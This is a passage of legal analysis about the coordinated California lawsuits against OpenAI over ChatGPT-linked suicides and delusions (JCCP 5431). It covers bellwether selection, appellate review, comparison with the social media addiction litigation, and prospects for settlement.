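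Lawyers on both sides have an incentive to nominate atypical cases. Plaintiffs' lawyers prefer a sympathetic person with no earlier illness, and defendants prefer someone with a long medical history. Averaging the two extremes does not produce a typical case, as a federal appeals court pointed out in *In re Chevron U.S.A.* (1997). In that case, over 3,000 people blamed Chevron for contamination in a Houston neighbourhood, and the trial judge let each side pick 15 plaintiffs for the first trial. The appeals court refused to let the outcome count against anyone else, because these were the 15 best and 15 worst claims.

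Random selection avoids this but works poorly for a small, varied group. A random draw of three suits from the original twelve in JCCP 5431 would have a 6 in 11 chance of missing both suits involving minors, Raine and Lacey.

Settlements distort the sample further. A defendant can settle a risky suit shortly before trial, and a plaintiff can drop a weak one. A social media plaintiff known as R.K.C. was due for trial in July 2026 but settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dismissed his claims against Meta without payment. Other plaintiffs therefore did not learn how a jury would have viewed his evidence.

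The Raines' suit is a strong candidate to be tried first in JCCP 5431. It is the oldest, OpenAI has answered it, discovery had begun, and Adam lived in California, so the judge need not decide whether another state's law applies. Its trial would be a useful guide for the Laceys and probably for the families of young adults who died by suicide, but a poor one for Brooks or Hannah Madden, whose juries would have to decide whether a chatbot caused delusions. Schulman would learn more from trying one suicide suit and one delusion suit than two of either kind.

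### Review by a higher court

The breast implant and Ford decisions both came from requests for a writ of mandate, which section 404.6 allows soon after a coordination order. The Ford case shows that a party can also request a writ to challenge a refusal to add suits. If the petitioners' lawyers served Murphy's order promptly, the Raines and First County Bank had until late February 2026, or early March with an extension, to request a writ. No such request appears in coverage of the proceeding.

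The appeal court can choose to review most other pretrial rulings early, but it seldom does. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI can ask that court for a writ, but it would have to show that waiting for an ordinary appeal would be inadequate. Appeal courts turn down most such requests without giving reasons. The California Supreme Court held in *Kowis v. Howard* (1992) that a refusal of this kind does not decide the legal question, so OpenAI could raise it again after a verdict. Schulman can improve the chances of early review by stating, under section 166.1 of the Code of Civil Procedure, that a controlling legal question is open to serious dispute and that an answer could speed up the litigation. The question of whether a chatbot is a product would be a strong candidate for such a statement.

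A party usually cannot bring an ordinary appeal until there is a final judgment in its own suit, but it does not have to wait for the other suits to end. If Schulman dismissed the strict liability claims in all 33 suits but left the negligence claims standing, no family could appeal until its own suit ended, perhaps years later. If he instead dismissed First County Bank's entire suit on the ground that OpenAI owed Suzanne Adams no duty, the bank could appeal at once while the other suits continued.

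Either way, the case would go to the First Appellate District, the reviewing court that Murphy designated. Having a single reviewing court prevents conflicting appellate rulings in the coordinated cases.

Schulman's rulings will not be precedent, no matter how many suits they cover. An appellate court's opinion becomes precedent as soon as the court certifies it for publication. An unpublished opinion applies only to its own case, and lawyers generally may not cite it in others. If the California Supreme Court agrees to review a published opinion, the opinion normally has only persuasive force while the review is pending.

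The federal appeals court for California can also seek a statewide answer by asking the California Supreme Court to resolve an open question of state law. The separate federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate could therefore lead to a ruling that binds Schulman, even though he has no control over that suit.

### What happened in the social media cases

The nearest comparison is Kuhl's proceeding, JCCP 5255, in which young people and their families say that social media platforms addicted users and damaged their mental health. It dates from 24 October 2022, and its first trial was due to begin 39 months later, on 27 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*. The same interval from the petition of 14 November 2025 would put the first ChatGPT trial in February 2029.

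In March 2026, the jury in that trial awarded a plaintiff known as Kaley G.M. $6 million from Meta and YouTube, half of it in punitive damages. Both companies deny liability and are appealing. Kuhl had dismissed the plaintiffs' product liability claims in 2023, so the case went to the jury on negligence. OpenAI could likewise persuade Schulman that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product and still lose at trial on negligence.

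Since the verdict, the companies have continued to settle with plaintiffs one at a time as trials approach. TikTok settled with S.J. and K.D.B. on undisclosed terms, leaving Meta, YouTube and Snapchat to face them in a trial due to start on 28 October. Kuhl has scheduled further trials for 16 March and 6 August 2027. The lawyers must prepare all three suits left in the first pool for the March date, whether or not she tries them together. If one settles at the last minute, the jury can still hear another.

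In August 2026, during a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to the largest settlement, which covers claims by state attorneys general. The Daily Journal reports that Meta could pay up to $17.1 billion and would change Facebook and Instagram if the federal judge approves. The deal would not resolve any of the individual suits before Kuhl. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that it may have encouraged the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October. OpenAI could likewise reach a deal with the states that changes ChatGPT for everyone without paying the families in JCCP 5431.

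In November 2026, an appeal court upheld a ruling against four school districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, according to Law360. Kuhl, the coordination trial judge, had issued the ruling in June 2024. It shut out a whole category of plaintiffs and remained in force during the more than two years before the appeal was decided.

#### Differences in size and in the kind of harm

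Nearly 3,000 suits are pending before Kuhl, compared with 33 in JCCP 5431. She told the lawyers that "we're going to try and find a way to take them to trial", but no judge could hold that many trials, whereas Schulman could try all 33 with help from a few colleagues. He may also reach a first trial sooner, because the common evidence comes mainly from one company and the lawyers know their clients. In Los Angeles, Kuhl had to set aside three suits from the newer pool because lawyers could not reach the plaintiffs.

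The number of defendants also affects bargaining. A social media plaintiff is suing four groups of companies and can settle with some and go to trial against the rest. Most ChatGPT plaintiffs have sued only OpenAI's companies and Altman, who would presumably settle together or not at all. First County Bank is an exception because it has also sued Microsoft.

The $6 million figure is a weak guide to what a ChatGPT case is worth. Kaley G.M. is alive, whereas seven of the first twelve suits in JCCP 5431 concern a death. Jurors may give more to parents who have lost a child, or less if they assign much of the blame elsewhere. At an average of $6 million each, 3,000 suits would come to about $18 billion and 33 suits to $198 million, so the suits already in JCCP 5431 put much less financial pressure on OpenAI than the social media suits put on Meta. The new suits that a large verdict might attract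 are a greater risk to OpenAI.

### Whether coordination helps to settle the suits

Coverage of JCCP 5431 up to early December 2026 does not mention settlement talks with OpenAI. Such talks are usually confidential, so this is weak evidence that there have been none.

The last of the seven factors is the likelihood of settlement without coordination. The petitioners' lawyers mainly argued instead that coordination would promote settlement. They wrote in the San Francisco Superior Court memorandum that mass tort settlements "almost always" depend on a coordinated proceeding, a federal multidistrict litigation or a class action. They added that parties in coordinated suits must draw up organised plans for mediation or settlement, at the court's urging.

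Earlier suits by the two groups behind the petition are a counterexample to the first claim. In November 2025 the groups had six suits against Character.AI in federal courts in several states. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) notes that the company settled without a coordinated proceeding like this one. A company can negotiate with six families individually, especially when the same lawyers represent them. The second claim is also overstated, because a judge can order a settlement conference in an ordinary California suit and no judge can make the parties agree.

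The argument is stronger for large groups of suits. A company that settles wants to know how many claims remain, and it can find out more easily when they are all before one judge. In 2007, for example, the drug company Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over its painkiller Vioxx, on condition that at least 85% of eligible plaintiffs accepted. Juries had by then decided fewer than 20 cases, most of them in Merck's favour. The judges in charge of the federal litigation and of coordinated suits in several states, including California, had pressed the two sides to negotiate.

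A settlement for the ChatGPT plaintiffs might work similarly. OpenAI would offer a total sum, and an independent administrator would divide it according to factors such as age, injury and medical history. Under California's ethics rules, a lawyer who settles for several clients together must get each client's informed written consent, so a family could refuse and continue towards trial. If too many refused, OpenAI could withdraw the offer.

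Future claims are the main obstacle to such a deal. OpenAI cannot buy a release from people who have not yet sued, and in July plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to double. California generally gives people two years to sue over an injury or death, and gives more time to minors and to some people who could not have discovered the cause. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so most adults' claims over that model should expire by February 2028. The company would then know much better how many GPT-4o claims it faces, but claims over its newer models would keep arriving.

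Coordination can also hinder settlement by postponing trial. In the social media litigation, companies have often settled with individual plaintiffs only when a jury trial was close. The Raines had been ahead of the other plaintiffs, so the delay may have reduced their bargaining power. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026), an interview published three weeks before the coordination hearing, that nobody had ever tried a suit over AI and a teenager's suicide. He added that a win before a jury would affect OpenAI so much that its risks were "far greater than a normal case".

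Edelson also described negotiating a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with Anthropic. He liked having no earlier deals for comparison, because he thinks other firms generally undervalue cases. This may be one reason the Raines objected to coordination, though Edelson did not make that connection. In JCCP 5431, another firm could settle first for a sum he considers too low, and OpenAI could treat that as the going rate.

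Legal rulings will also affect settlement amounts. When a federal panel put the copyright suits against OpenAI before one court, Peter Henderson, an assistant professor at Princeton, said consolidation would bring more consistency but "fewer tries from different plaintiffs to find a winning set of arguments", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk*. The same applies in JCCP 5431, where every family's claim will lose value at once if Schulman rules that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies, and gain value if he rejects that defence. Until he decides, neither side has much reason to settle all the suits unless it fears his ruling more than the other side does.
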